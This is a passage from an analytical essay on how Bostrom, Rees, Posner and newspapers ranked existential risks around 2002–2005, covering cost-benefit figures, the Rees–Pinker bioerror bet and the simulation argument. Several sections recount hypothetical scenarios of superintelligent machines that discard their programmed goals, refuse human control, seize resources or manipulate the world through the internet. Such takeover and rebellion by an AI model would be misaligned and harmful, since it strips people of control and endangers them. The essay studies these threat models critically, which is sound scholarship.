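- **The simulation argument.** Unless we are probably living in a simulation ourselves, either civilisations like ours almost never reach the posthuman stage or those that do almost never run detailed simulations of their ancestors. Bostrom found this pessimistic because it rules out many of the happier futures.
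- **Psychological bias.** People may misjudge risks in predictable ways, but he found the research contradictory and hard to transfer from personal dangers to existential ones.

From these arguments, Bostrom concluded that it would be "misguided" to set the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He did not show how he got from the arguments to the number. He called it a subjective opinion and wrote that he had no room to go into the details.

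Bostrom's 25% covers all four classes, so it is not an estimate of extinction, and it has no time limit. In the 2006 essay he set it beside Leslie's 30% and Rees's even odds for the survival of civilisation to 2100, although the three figures measure different things. He conceded that such estimates involve a lot of subjective judgement and that people who believe the risk is large may be more likely to publish books about it. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) described estimates of 10–20% for this century as "fairly typical" among people who had examined the subject. These lower numbers do not show that he had become more optimistic, because his own 25% was not limited to this century.

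None of these figures gives AI's share. Participants at a 2008 conference later estimated the dangers one by one.

Bostrom's case for action hardly depends on the figure, since he wrote in 2002 that even 1% would deserve very serious attention. In a 2013 paper, he calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, it could hold at least 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ (100 million) lives. A loss this large makes almost any existential risk look urgent, but it is the same for every bang on the list, so their relative probabilities still matter when choosing between them.

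### Which entries rested on evidence?

The best-documented dangers are near the bottom of the ranking, which is partly reasonable. As Bostrom argued in 2013, humanity has survived disease and asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to end it in the next hundred, but humanity has no such record with new technologies. Most of the risk might therefore lie in speculative scenarios to which no scientific method can assign precise probabilities. He added that a scientific analysis may contain a mistake. For the Brookhaven collider, the chance that physicists overlooked something is much greater than the tiny probability of disaster they calculated.

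These are good reasons to take unprecedented dangers seriously, but they do not settle how to rank them. Of the top five, nuclear war and engineered disease had the firmest support in 2002, because nuclear weapons existed and a laboratory had accidentally made a virus deadlier. Even this evidence showed only that mass death was possible, not extinction. The case for nanotechnology and superintelligence rested on argument alone, and nothing known at the time would have refuted a critic who ranked superintelligence first or eighth.

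Simulation shutdown is the hardest entry to assess. Greene's version of the simulation argument, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), has three possibilities: almost all civilisations die out before they can simulate their ancestors, almost all the survivors have no interest in doing so, or we are probably simulated ourselves. The argument assumes that a simulated mind can be conscious, and that if simulated worlds far outnumber real ones and look the same from inside, we should bet on being in a simulated one. Greene reports that Bostrom would divide his confidence among the three possibilities, which makes the chance that we live in a simulation about one in three.

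Two philosophers objected to the argument. Brian Weatherson criticised the assumption about how to bet, and Jonathan Birch argued that we would need as much evidence for the premises as we have for having two real hands. Greene answers that our hands would be real in a simulation too, only made of something unexpected. He thinks the argument should be treated like a scientific claim because it starts from ordinary expectations about future technology.

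Even if the simulation argument succeeds, it shows only that we may be simulated. Extinction also requires somebody to end the simulation. Greene suggests they might do so if simulated people began to run simulations of their own, because the original computer would have to carry the entire load, and programmers today usually terminate a program that exhausts the machine. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) argues that ending a closed simulation would leave its inhabitants essentially unaffected, because what a person should expect to experience next does not depend on whether someone else's computer keeps running. That is a minority view of physics, but it shows how many disputed steps the third-place ranking depends on. Bostrom said that it would be dishonest to omit the entry until somebody refuted the argument. This justifies including it, but not ranking it above superintelligence, which would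 be third without it.

Good-story bias is another reason for caution about the order. Bostrom used it to discount the war with robots, but several of his leading entries would also make good films, including the lunatic with a doomsday virus and the world that turns out to be a simulation. Beard and Torres write that early reading of speculative fiction strongly influenced many scholars in the field. If so, the people who draw up the lists may share the bias they warn about.

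In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that Bostrom ranked risks by probability without calculating any probabilities. That is a fair complaint. Writing after the arrival of COVID-19, they also find it curious that pandemics and extreme warming rank so low. COVID-19 is weaker evidence against the ranking, because it killed millions of people without threatening the survival of the species, and they acknowledge that Bostrom would class it as merely catastrophic. They disagree more deeply with the grid, which puts genocide in a lower category because it is local. They argue that those who commit genocide are trying to remake humanity permanently, and that classifying risks only by their effect on the whole species hides this.

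### The posthuman ideal

Bostrom defines failure in relation to posthumanity in three of the four classes, so a world that lived in peace but never developed much further technology would count as a crunch. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that under this approach a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technical progress would both be existential disasters. They doubt that many people would agree. As evidence that few people share the underlying philosophy, they cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, whose members favour enhancing humans through technology. Of the 760 respondents, 90% were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. The survey shows who joined the association, but it is weaker evidence of how many other people might share some of its aims.

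Schuster and Woods see a contradiction with Bostrom's own rule of action, "maxipok", which tells people to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome". Remaining human forever would not be okay by his definition. Bostrom acknowledged some of the difficulty, admitting that nobody can identify a shriek without first deciding what is desirable. If a desirable future must include the people now alive, he wrote, then even a smooth transition eighty years away would be a disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He left that problem unsolved. In 2013 he replaced the four names with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. He kept the ideal, which he now called "technological maturity", meaning close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

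Cremer and Kemp credit Bostrom for stating his values openly, since readers can then reject them. They prefer to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are good, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly proposes that existential risk should mean primarily extinction. Under that definition, the list of bangs is unchanged, with superintelligence still fourth, but the shrieks involving superintelligence no longer count. Some of those shrieks would still worry people with no interest in posthumanity. For example, if a small group used a superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently, that would be a disaster by most moral standards, even if the group killed nobody.

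## Which dangers did Martin Rees put first in 2003?

Martin Rees put engineered diseases first, whether released deliberately or by accident. Unlike Bostrom, he did not number the dangers, and he was asking about a different loss, the collapse of present civilisation, which could leave many people alive. His book mentions superintelligent machines, but not in any chapter title.

Rees was Astronomer Royal, an honorary post for a leading British astronomer. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision about the book, he said he was not an expert in many of the sciences involved and had tried to quote people who were.

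### Small groups with the power of states

During the Cold War, only the few people who ran the nuclear superpowers could have destroyed civilisation. Rees asked what would happen if ordinary citizens could do it too. If millions of people had that power, one irrational act or one mistake would be enough. He suspected that such a world was too unstable ever to come about. But long before then, millions of people would be able to cause harm on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks of the day. If such attacks kept coming and nobody could prevent them, fear and economic damage might wear society down.

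Rees's argument holds even if people become no worse. He told Vision that only a small fraction of people had ever wanted mass destruction, and that until now each of them could do only limited damage. New technology increases the damage one person can do, and an interconnected society spreads it further. He also distinguished biology from nuclear weapons, much as Joy had. In a lecture at Harvard, *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014), he said that it is hard to make a hydrogen bomb in secret, whereas millions of people will one day be able to misuse biotechnology.

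Rees was less convincing on remedies. Yetman (2026) writes in *A Scientist From The Early 2000s Predicted Humanity's Odds Of Surviving* that the book calls for worldwide regulation of new technology. But Rees thought such rules would be about as hard to enforce as the drug laws. The reviewer for The Independent found few other proposals beyond narrowing the gap between rich and poor and accepting the kind of surveillance once found only in police states.

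### The order and proportions of the book

The bookseller eCampus lists the page on which each chapter begins, so it is easy to work out how much room each subject gets.

| Chapter | Pages | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Shock | 16 | How far new technology may change human life |
| The Doomsday Clock | 16 | Nuclear war |
| Post-2000 Threats: Terror and Error | 20 | Nuclear terrorism, bioterror and bioerror |
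| Perpetrators and Palliatives | 12 | Who might attack, and what might stop them |
| Slowing Science Down? | 16 | Limits on research |
| Baseline Natural Hazards | 10 | Asteroids |
| Human Threats to Earth | 16 | Damage to the environment and climate |
| Extreme Risks: A Pascalian Wager | 20 | Experiments that might destroy the Earth |
| The Doomsday Philosophers | 6 | The doomsday argument |
| Three closing chapters | 44 | The future of science, life in the cosmos, and space travel |

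A prologue and an epilogue fill the other 12 pages. Chapter length is a poor guide to how worried Rees was, since collider accidents and similar experiments get as much room as terror and error, although he thought them far less likely. He included asteroids as a baseline. In the 2014 lecture, Rees put a person's chance of dying in a global asteroid disaster at a few in a million. He estimated that the yearly risk of nuclear destruction during the Cold War was about 10,000 times the risk from asteroids.

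Rees could point to a real case for the biological danger, while grey goo was more speculative. In *Worst possible scenarios*, King (2003) retells Rees's account of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose members searched Africa for the Ebola virus in the 1990s and failed to find it. Rees suggests that ten years later they could have bought the ingredients over the internet and made the virus in their own laboratory.

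Rees also asked how small the risk from colliders must be, a question that Jaffe and colleagues had declined to answer. The book says that experiments with a possible "doomsday downside" should need public approval. In 2014 Rees considered specific thresholds. Odds of one in ten million might seem good enough, because a devastating asteroid is more likely than that to strike within a year. The public might still demand one in a billion, or even one in a trillion. But Rees said he would be uncomfortable telling a congressional committee that the chance of his being wrong about physics at that frontier was less than one in a billion. He added that refusing an experiment might mean missing something as valuable as a new source of energy.

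Reviewers paid much less attention to machines. The Independent mentioned super-intelligent robots once before turning to biology. King described germs and nanomachines but no thinking computers. The philosopher A. C. Grayling, in *Apocalypse Now*, summed up the threats as nuclear, biological and environmental. The former diplomat Crispin Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, sorted the direct threats into governments with powerful weapons, ideological groups, and scientists who might destroy the world by mistake. Yetman, writing in 2026, included AI among the main threats Rees had identified, but this probably reflects what readers now look for more than what the book emphasized.

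### What "fifty-fifty" meant

Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" would last until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". He told Vision that he meant a 50% chance of a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, and that he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. Many people have wrongly reported his estimate as a 50% chance of human extinction. In 2014 he repeated that he had not expected humanity to wipe itself out. Most of what he feared was therefore a global catastrophic risk but not an existential one.

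Rees's explanation to Vision is a somewhat weaker claim than the sentence in the book, since a civilisation might suffer a terrible setback and still survive.

His publishers encouraged the misreading. Tickell notes that the British edition was subtitled *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival* and that the title had originally ended in a question mark. King told readers of The Spectator that humankind had at best an even chance of lasting another hundred years. The science website io9 made the same mistake about a decade later, in an article that quotes Rees saying he was worried about something that would "significantly set back civilization".

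Rees's 50% figure is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. The Independent's reviewer called it "pretty much guesswork" because most of the dangers combined a very small chance with an enormous loss. If that is right, those dangers cannot add up to anything near 50%, so most of the figure has to come from the few that Rees thought fairly likely, above all the misuse of biology and a future nuclear confrontation.

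Tickell suspected that many readers would remember earlier prophecies of doom that had failed, and he had more faith than Rees in human ingenuity. Those failed predictions do count against Rees, despite Bostrom's point that only survivors can look back on their record, because the disaster Rees had in mind would leave many survivors. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports his case, and he cited President Kennedy's reported view that the odds of disaster had been between one in three and even. If one crisis was that dangerous, an even chance over a whole century is not extravagant, though Kennedy was guessing too.

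### The bet with Steven Pinker

In 2002, Rees made a shorter-term prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event". It had to happen "within a six month period starting no later than" 31 December 2020. *All We Have Is Each Other*, by the musician Bob Ostertag, quotes further terms, which say that "casualties" should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment and exclude indirect deaths. The Independent was therefore wrong to report that the bet required a million people to be killed. It also gave the stake as $1,000, but when the psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, the stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

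Rees and Pinker set out their opposing views in a joint article, *Wagering on catastrophe* (Rees, 2021). Pinker, who had documented long declines in violence, poverty and disease, argued that pessimists get credit for seeming serious, and that any extreme, specific kind of event that has never happened before is unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction, that only a fraction of those have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a superbug, and that complicated plots tend to fail through incompetence, defection or surveillance. Rees replied that one sudden loss can wipe out many years of gradual gains, so averages are a poor guide when rare, extreme events dominate the risk. He added that even one successful plot would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

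COVID-19 then easily passed the threshold. But the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed to wait because neither thought the matter was settled.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win their bet if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin for Covid was more likely than not, as the science writer Matt Ridley (2024) described in The Spectator. Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, explained that they took this rule from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). The question resolved as "No",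 so Pinker won under their rule.

This is little evidence of where the virus came from, because the rule depended on whether health agencies would commit themselves. Ridley pointed out that most had taken no position and that one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Ridley, who believes the virus leaked from the laboratory, asked both men for their own opinions. Rees thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory. Pinker remained uncertain but put the chance of a leak at 60%, so he thought he had probably been wrong even though he had won. Many specialists disagree with both of them. According to Science-Based Medicine, 23 of the 27 original members of the World Health Organization's advisory group on the question consider an animal origin the most likely, though they accept that the evidence is not conclusive.

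Even proof of a leak would support only part of Rees's argument. It would show that a biological error can kill millions, but the error would have happened at a large research institute with trained staff. Rees based his forecast on the thousands or even millions of people he thought would be able to cause a biological disaster by 2020.

### Rees on AI after the book

Nearly ten years after *Our Final Century*, Rees founded what became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. When io9 asked Rees which technology worried him most, he said it was too early to pick one. He thought the odds for civilisation were "about the same" as in 2003.

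By the time of his 2014 lecture, Rees clearly included machine intelligence among the dangers, though he placed it later than biology and was less certain about it. His "worst nightmare" was a fanatic with biological skills who believed the planet had a few billion people too many. He discussed machines only tentatively, as part of what might happen after 2050. A powerful computer, he said, might get into the internet and manipulate the rest of the world, with goals that had nothing to do with human wishes. He noted that experts were divided. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind thought the field already needed guidelines, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought such worries misguided. Rees did expect autonomous robots to transform society before 2100, even if they were brilliant at some tasks and hopeless at others.

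A year later he sounded more definite. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) wrote that concern about advanced AI was rising, "and rightly". He thought experts disagreed about how fast machines would overtake people but largely agreed that they were heading that way. He was still wary of giving dates. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, an article for the Cambridge centre CSER, he forecast a warmer and more crowded world by 2050 but said that nobody could predict the path of technology that far ahead.

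His next book on the subject, *On the Future* (2018), discusses AI and robotics alongside biotechnology. The New Statesman's reviewer found him surprisingly calm about machines replacing humanity, since the civilisation that followed might achieve things we cannot understand. This is close to Moravec's view of robots as our descendants, and it means that Rees does not count every future without humans as a disaster.

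In 2026 Rees gave an interview to the Greek journalist Manolis Andriotakis in *Και αν τα ρομπότ έχουν συνείδηση;* ("What if robots are conscious?"). He expected computers to keep getting more powerful, but he dismissed Kurzweil's "singularity", or runaway machine progress, and the idea that it might destroy everything as pure science fiction. He still thought electronic beings might eventually replace humans. Like Leslie, he said whether to welcome this depended largely on whether they were conscious, and he had not made up his mind.

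When asked about the greatest immediate danger, Rees named excessive dependence on global networks controlled by AI. The conversation had been about AI, so his answer may not mean that he now ranks this above engineered disease. Dependence on these networks could be dangerous without a superintelligence, and the concern resembles Leslie's worry in 1996 about the breakdown of important information systems. A fault or sabotage could spread through satellite navigation, air traffic control and supply chains. Rees said that if a large city lost electricity and the internet for only a few days, food would run out and social order would collapse, and that the same could happen worldwide because the networks are connected.

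## Why did Richard Posner set superintelligent robots aside in 2004?

Richard Posner thought machines cleverer than humans might arrive within decades and turn on their makers, but he left them out of the four dangers he studied in detail. In *Catastrophe*, Posner (2004) sorted the ways the human race might perish into four classes and chose one danger from each. AI belonged to the class of scientific accidents, from which he chose a particle collider accident.

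Posner was a judge who also taught law at the University of Chicago, and he was well known for applying economics to legal questions. The legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen (2004) writes in *Risky Business* that Posner took his inspiration from *Oryx and Crake*, a 2003 novel by Margaret Atwood in which bioterrorism and uncontrolled technology cause human extinction.

### Four classes and four examples

| Class | Danger he analysed | Others he considered |
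|---|---|---|
| Natural catastrophes | Asteroid impact | Earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics |
| Scientific accidents | A strangelet made in a collider | Self-copying nanomachines, superintelligent robots |
| Other unintended man-made catastrophes | Abrupt global warming | Loss of biodiversity |
| Intentional catastrophes | Bioterrorism | Nuclear winter, cyberterrorism |

Edward Parson's *The Big One* (2007), a long review of the book for economists, gives two reasons for the omissions. Posner thought that earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of species were not big enough to count. He thought nanomachines and superintelligent machines might be big enough, but would not be a real threat without decades of scientific progress. Neither reason explains the omission of nuclear war, which needed no new science and might have been big enough.

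The table of contents at Powell's, a bookseller, shows that Posner opened his chapter on method with the example of the collider and came back to it near the end. The publisher's summary there lists five possible extinction events, including nanomachines but not robots.

### What Posner wrote about robots

Luke Muehlhauser collected Posner's main passages on AI in *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Posner expected robots with human intelligence "decades, not centuries, hence", and more intelligent ones soon afterwards. He thought Kurzweil was probably right that computers would not stop at the human level. Humans might then become "the twenty-first century's chimpanzees", and robots might care as little for them as people do for other primates.

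Posner thought a robot could be dangerous without being conscious or having emotions. Without careful programming, robots might destroy indiscriminately and turn on their creators. Rosen quotes a passage in which robots might kill people, put them in zoos, or enslave them with mind control, as in *The Matrix*.

Posner described two dangers. The first, a badly programmed machine that destroys whatever is in its way, is close to Bostrom's example of the machine with the wrong goal. But Posner also imagined machines that become aware of themselves, reconsider their goals and refuse to be "bossed around by a dumber species". Muehlhauser points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not expect a rebellion. They thought a powerful machine with almost any goal would have a reason to use all the resources it could get, including those that people need to live. Careful programming might avoid a mistake,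 but it would be little help against a machine that later discards what its programmers gave it. The comparison with chimpanzees fits the argument about resources better, since people have harmed chimpanzees largely by taking their forests.

MIRI's article lists more than a dozen earlier writers on the dangers of AI whose work Posner did not seem to know, from the statistician I. J. Good in 1970 to Moravec, Joy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser concludes that Posner basically knew only Kurzweil's 1999 book. Posner had also read Rees's book, which mentions superintelligent machines, since he cites it when discussing strangelets.

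If Posner worked out the danger largely by himself, his agreement with Bostrom is some evidence that the worry was not limited to one small circle. Their agreement is weak evidence about timing, though, because Bostrom also relied partly on Kurzweil.

Posner's unfamiliarity with this literature probably limited what he could say about AI, but it does not fully explain why he left it out. In a 2008 chapter on policy for the collection that Bostrom and Cirkovic edited, he again discussed asteroids, the collider, global warming and bioterrorism, but not AI, although one of his editors was by then a leading writer on the subject.

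### Was the danger too far away?

Parson's explanation fits Posner's own forecast, since both refer to decades. But Posner wrote "decades, not centuries" to stress how soon the machines might come. In his fourth chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he also treated distance as a reason to start work on a danger rather than set it aside. He wrote that the total risk would be greater several decades later, so there was time to prepare, "but we must begin".

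Posner's later argument about climate can be used both for and against setting robots aside. In 2008 he wrote that if disastrous warming were at least fifty years away, it would make sense to wait for science to find a cheap solution. The same reasoning could apply to robots. But he also gave an example in which a smaller payment now is worthwhile. In it, warming has a 70% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss in 20 years. In ten years everyone will know whether the loss is coming, and spending $500 billion then will prevent it.

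At an interest rate of 3%, the $500 billion is worth about $372 billion today. Multiplied by the 70% chance that anyone will have to pay it, the expected cost is $260 billion. (Posner gives $297.5 billion because he discounted incorrectly.) Suppose that imposing modest emissions controls immediately would speed up technology enough to halve the later price. The controls would then save an expected $130 billion, so they would be worth imposing at a cost of $100 billion. Early research on building safe machines could be worth funding for the same reason, though nobody in 2004 could have said how much it would save.

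Peter (2005) offered another explanation in *Catastrophe*, a review on the Bayesian Investor blog. He was disappointed that Posner gave so little attention to AI, and guessed that an expert in law and economics had little to add to a mainly engineering problem that better laws were unlikely to solve. This is plausible but incomplete, because deflecting an asteroid is an engineering problem too. Peter also noticed that Posner claimed primitive nanotechnology assemblers already existed, which was apparently false. If Posner believed this, he is unlikely to have dropped nanotechnology only because it was remote.

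A better explanation may lie in his method, which requires figures that nobody had for AI.

### The price of human extinction

Parson connects Posner's use of cost-benefit analysis to a 1947 American court case in which Judge Learned Hand proposed that people should be liable for an accident if they could have prevented it for less than its expected loss (its probability times the damage).

Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. If someone would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the implied value of that person's life is $70 divided by 0.00001, or $7 million. Posner used this figure for Americans. For risks below one in a million he used a much lower value, $50,000 per life in his calculation of extinction, partly because people tend to ignore very small risks. He then doubled the world population of 6 billion to account for the future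 lives that extinction would prevent. Twelve billion lives at $50,000 each come to $600 trillion.

The reduction is the oddest step in the calculation. In *The End of the World As We Know It?*, an article for the Harvard student newspaper, Daniel Hemel reports that the philosopher Peter Singer called it "bizarre". Hemel found it rather intuitive, since at some point people stop paying for slightly better seat belts. Parson objects that the standard method already accounts for people paying less to avoid a smaller risk, and that Posner had no good reason to reduce the value of the life as well. However, the reduction lowers Posner's estimate of the loss, so removing it would strengthen his case for precautions.

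### The collider calculation

The Brookhaven collider cost $600 million to build and was expected to cost $130 million a year to run. Posner made what he called a "wild guess" that its research was worth $250 million a year. He put the chance of a strangelet disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, which gives an expected loss of $600 trillion ÷ 10 million, or $60 million a year. The table shows the totals for the ten years the machine was due to run, discounted at the 3% rate Parson uses in his reworking.

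| Item | Per year | Present value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the research | $250 million | $2,133 million |
| Construction | None | −$600 million |
| Running costs | −$130 million | −$1,109 million |
| **Balance without the risk** | | **$424 million** |
| Expected loss from extinction | −$60 million | −$512 million |
| **Balance with the risk** | | **−$88 million** |

On these figures, the collider was not worth building, but the margin is very small. The project would break even if the research were worth $260 million a year instead of $250 million, or if the chance of disaster were about 1 in 12 million a year. Posner thought the true value of the research was probably lower than his guess, because its purpose was to satisfy scientific curiosity about the early universe. If that value is below $200 million a year, the collider's costs exceed its benefits even with no risk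 of disaster.

The probability is a much bigger problem. Posner chose a number between two published upper limits. He took the limit from Jaffe and colleagues to be 1 in 500,000 over ten years, or 1 in 5 million a year. Parson says Posner was using an early draft, and that the revised limit was 1 in 500,000 a year. Posner gave the limit from Dar and colleagues as about 1 in 500 million a year, a hundred times lower than the figure in Kapusta's account.

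| Chance of disaster per year | Origin | Expected loss per year | Present value over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | Jaffe and colleagues' main limit, according to Parson | $1.2 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | Posner's guess | $60 million | $512 million |
| 1 in 500 million | Dar's limit, according to Posner | $1.2 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | Jaffe and colleagues' lowest limit, according to Parson | $1,200 | $10,000 |

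The collider fails badly in the first row and passes easily in the last two. These limits are upper bounds rather than best estimates, so a physicist who shows that a chance is below 1 in 500,000 may still believe it is zero. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2000) notes that the Brookhaven physicists did not rest their case on these limits alone. Harvard physicists told Hemel that the risk was effectively zero. One of them, Gary Feldman, said that weighing risks against benefits is not helpful when the risk is so close to zero.

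Rosen reports that Posner admitted the figures were "arbitrary". Posner suggested that Congress could be told the odds of disaster and the benefits lost by closing the machine, without putting a monetary value on human life. Rosen asks what purpose the calculations would then serve. One answer is that they show which number matters most. The limits in the table differ by a factor of a million, so arguing about the running costs would be a waste of time.

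### Working backwards from spending

Posner also used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis for dangers with no known probability. He divided the government's spending on prevention by the loss it was trying to prevent. If the government spends $1 billion to avert a loss of $100 billion, it is acting as if the chance were 1 in 100. If the real chance is clearly much higher, it may be spending too little.

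| Danger | Yearly spending | Loss | Implied chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid that kills 1.5 billion people | About $4 million | $3 quadrillion | About 1 in 770 million |
| Abrupt global warming | $1.7 billion | $66.6 trillion | 1 in 39,000 |
| Biological attack that kills 100 million Americans | $2 billion | $1 quadrillion | 1 in 500,000 |

The result for asteroids can be compared with the geological record. Parson puts the real chance of such an impact at about 1 in 250,000 a year, so the case for spending more is strong. For a biological attack, Posner could only say that 1 in 500,000 seemed too low.

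Posner's figure for warming shows how carelessly he worked. Parson found that the book's figure of 1 in 388,000 is wrong by a factor of ten. Posner apparently did not notice, because he used the same number in a talk in Washington in March 2005, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*. Parson also corrected the spending figure, which left out research on energy technology, and placed the disaster a few decades in the future. The implied chance then rose to about 1 in 10,000 a year, and Parson thought existing spending might be about right.

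Deciding what counts as spending on prevention is also hard. Reason's reporter objected that Posner had counted only direct spending on biodefence and ignored intelligence work, military action and ordinary medical research. The reporter guessed that including these would put the implied chance of a biological attack between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, which he found much harder to call too low.

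The technique also has a mathematical limit, which Posner partly acknowledged when he called the result "just a clue". Let E be the yearly spending, L the loss and P the probability remaining after the spending. Suppose that P = k/Eᵃ, where k is a constant and a measures how well the spending works. The total of spending and expected loss is smallest when E = a × P × L. Comparing E with P × L therefore gives the right budget only if a equals 1, meaning that doubling the spending halves the risk. Parson points out that if no available measure reduces the risk, the right amount to spend is zero, however large the loss.

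### Why AI did not fit

Nobody could supply these numbers for superintelligent robots. There was no record of past disasters and no published limit on the probability. Governments were spending essentially nothing to prevent a takeover by machines, so the inverse method would have given an implied probability of zero. Nobody knew how much a given amount of spending would reduce the risk.

But a missing probability cannot be the whole explanation. Posner analysed abrupt warming, though he wrote in 2008 that no probability could be assigned to it, and biological attacks, though he did not know their probability either. He also made up a number for the collider, and could have done the same for robots. At 1 in 10 million a year, extinction by robots would have the same expected loss as extinction by strangelet, $60 million a year. Somebody who expected machines to surpass humans within decades,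 and thought they might treat people like chimpanzees, would probably choose a much higher probability.

Posner's method makes the size of the loss depend on its probability. He valued lives around the world at about $2 million each when the yearly risk was above one in a million, as for the smaller asteroid. At that value, twelve billion lives are worth $24 quadrillion, which is 40 times his figure for extinction by collider. To put a dollar figure on extinction by robots, he would first have had to decide whether its yearly chance was above or below one in a million, even though the number of deaths would be the same either way.

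Governments also had a clear decision to make about each of the four dangers Posner kept, but not about AI. Congress could close the collider, NASA could buy telescopes, and governments could tax emissions or restrict work with dangerous germs. Posner thought that slowing technology down might be the right response to scientific accidents, including those involving AI. But in 2004 there was no single AI machine to switch off, and slowing the whole field would have meant giving up useful software for an unknown gain in safety. Posner did not work through the case of AI, so this explanation is an inference from his choices, but it accounts for them better than how far off superintelligent robots seemed would alone.

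### An uneven framework

Parson mainly criticises Posner for promising a common way to analyse very different dangers and then not using it consistently. In Posner's scenarios, the collider might destroy the Earth, the biological attack kills 100 million Americans, and the abrupt warming permanently reduces economic output by 20%. Parson wonders how so small an economic loss met Posner's own definition of a catastrophe. Permanently losing a fifth of the world's income would be terrible, but it is hard to see why that belongs in the book if natural pandemics do not.

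Posner also abandoned the framework when he turned from measuring risks to reducing them. For warming, he relied on a simple argument about how markets respond to an emissions tax, without asking what the reductions would cost. For bioterrorism, he argued that Americans should accept some limits on civil liberties and scientific freedom, though he could not put a price on those limits. Parson concludes that the calculations show at most that governments should do more, but not what they should do or how much.

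Other critics disagreed about whether the framework was worth saving. Lisa Heinzerling (2005), in *The Accidental Environmentalist*, thought the book could be split into a very fine one on the limits of such methods and a disappointing one that relies on them anyway. The risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff was more sympathetic, writing in *Thinking about the indeterminate* (Issues in Science and Technology) that Posner used economics to inform decisions, not to dictate them. But he asked how anyone can know that society is doing too little about some risks and too much about others without knowing how large those risks are.

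Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed that when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later. Regulators could apply that rule to AI without estimating the probability of harm. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each would be worth the cost on its own. Setting AI aside could therefore also have affected the right policy on the dangers Posner kept.

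Still, Posner deserves credit for trying to work out how much risk a scientific experiment may impose on everyone. Parson found him persuasive on the broad points that these dangers are real and get too little attention, and that there is a good case for doing more. Stone (2005), in *Anti-Prognostication*, adds that cost-benefit analysis can correct predictable mistakes in how people think about risk. Posner believed, for example, that people stop listening after too many false prophecies of doom.

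Posner also did not claim to have ranked the dangers. Bostrom (2009) observed that Posner gave no numerical estimate of the risk of extinction and called it only "significant". His choice of the collider therefore does not mean that he thought strangelets were more likely than hostile robots.

Some of Posner's proposals could have applied to AI even though his calculations did not. He wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an "undue risk" to human survival, and a "science court" of experts to review dangerous government projects. The court would not have reviewed most AI work in companies, but the board would have covered any scientific research. Rosen thought few of the proposals had a realistic chance of adoption in America.

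## How did newspapers, governments and international bodies rank the same dangers?

In April 2005 the Guardian, a British newspaper, rated robots as great a danger as nuclear war, and a more likely one. For the article, *What a way to go*, Ravilious (2005) asked ten scientists to name the biggest danger to Earth and assessed how likely each danger was. The main international reports of those years left robots out or mentioned them only in passing.

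### Robots in the Guardian and *Discover*

The Guardian's list described in words how likely each danger was in the next 70 years and gave it a danger score, with higher scores for worse harm. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose forecasts had alarmed Joy, supplied the entry on robots, which stood out among more familiar dangers.

| Danger | Chance within 70 years | Danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | High | 8 |
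| Nuclear war | Low | 8 |
| Viral pandemic | Very high | 3 |
| Terrorism | Very high | 2 |

The "chance" for robots was the chance that superintelligent robots would exist, while for nuclear war it was the chance of the disaster itself. Combining the two columns would put robots ahead of the other three, but it would leave out the probability that such robots do serious harm once they exist. If, for example, "high" means 70% and the probability of serious harm is one in ten, the chance of a disaster is 7%, which most people would call low.

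The Guardian gave no such number. Moravec might not have accepted the question, since he described the robots as humanity's heirs and so did not see their arrival as simply a loss.

The American science magazine *Discover* had published a longer list, *20 Ways the World Could End* (Powell and Martindale, 2000), in its twentieth-anniversary issue. The list sorted the dangers by cause. *How the World Ends* (2023), a collection from *Astronomy* magazine, reprints all twenty.

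| Group | Dangers, in *Discover*'s order |
|---|---|
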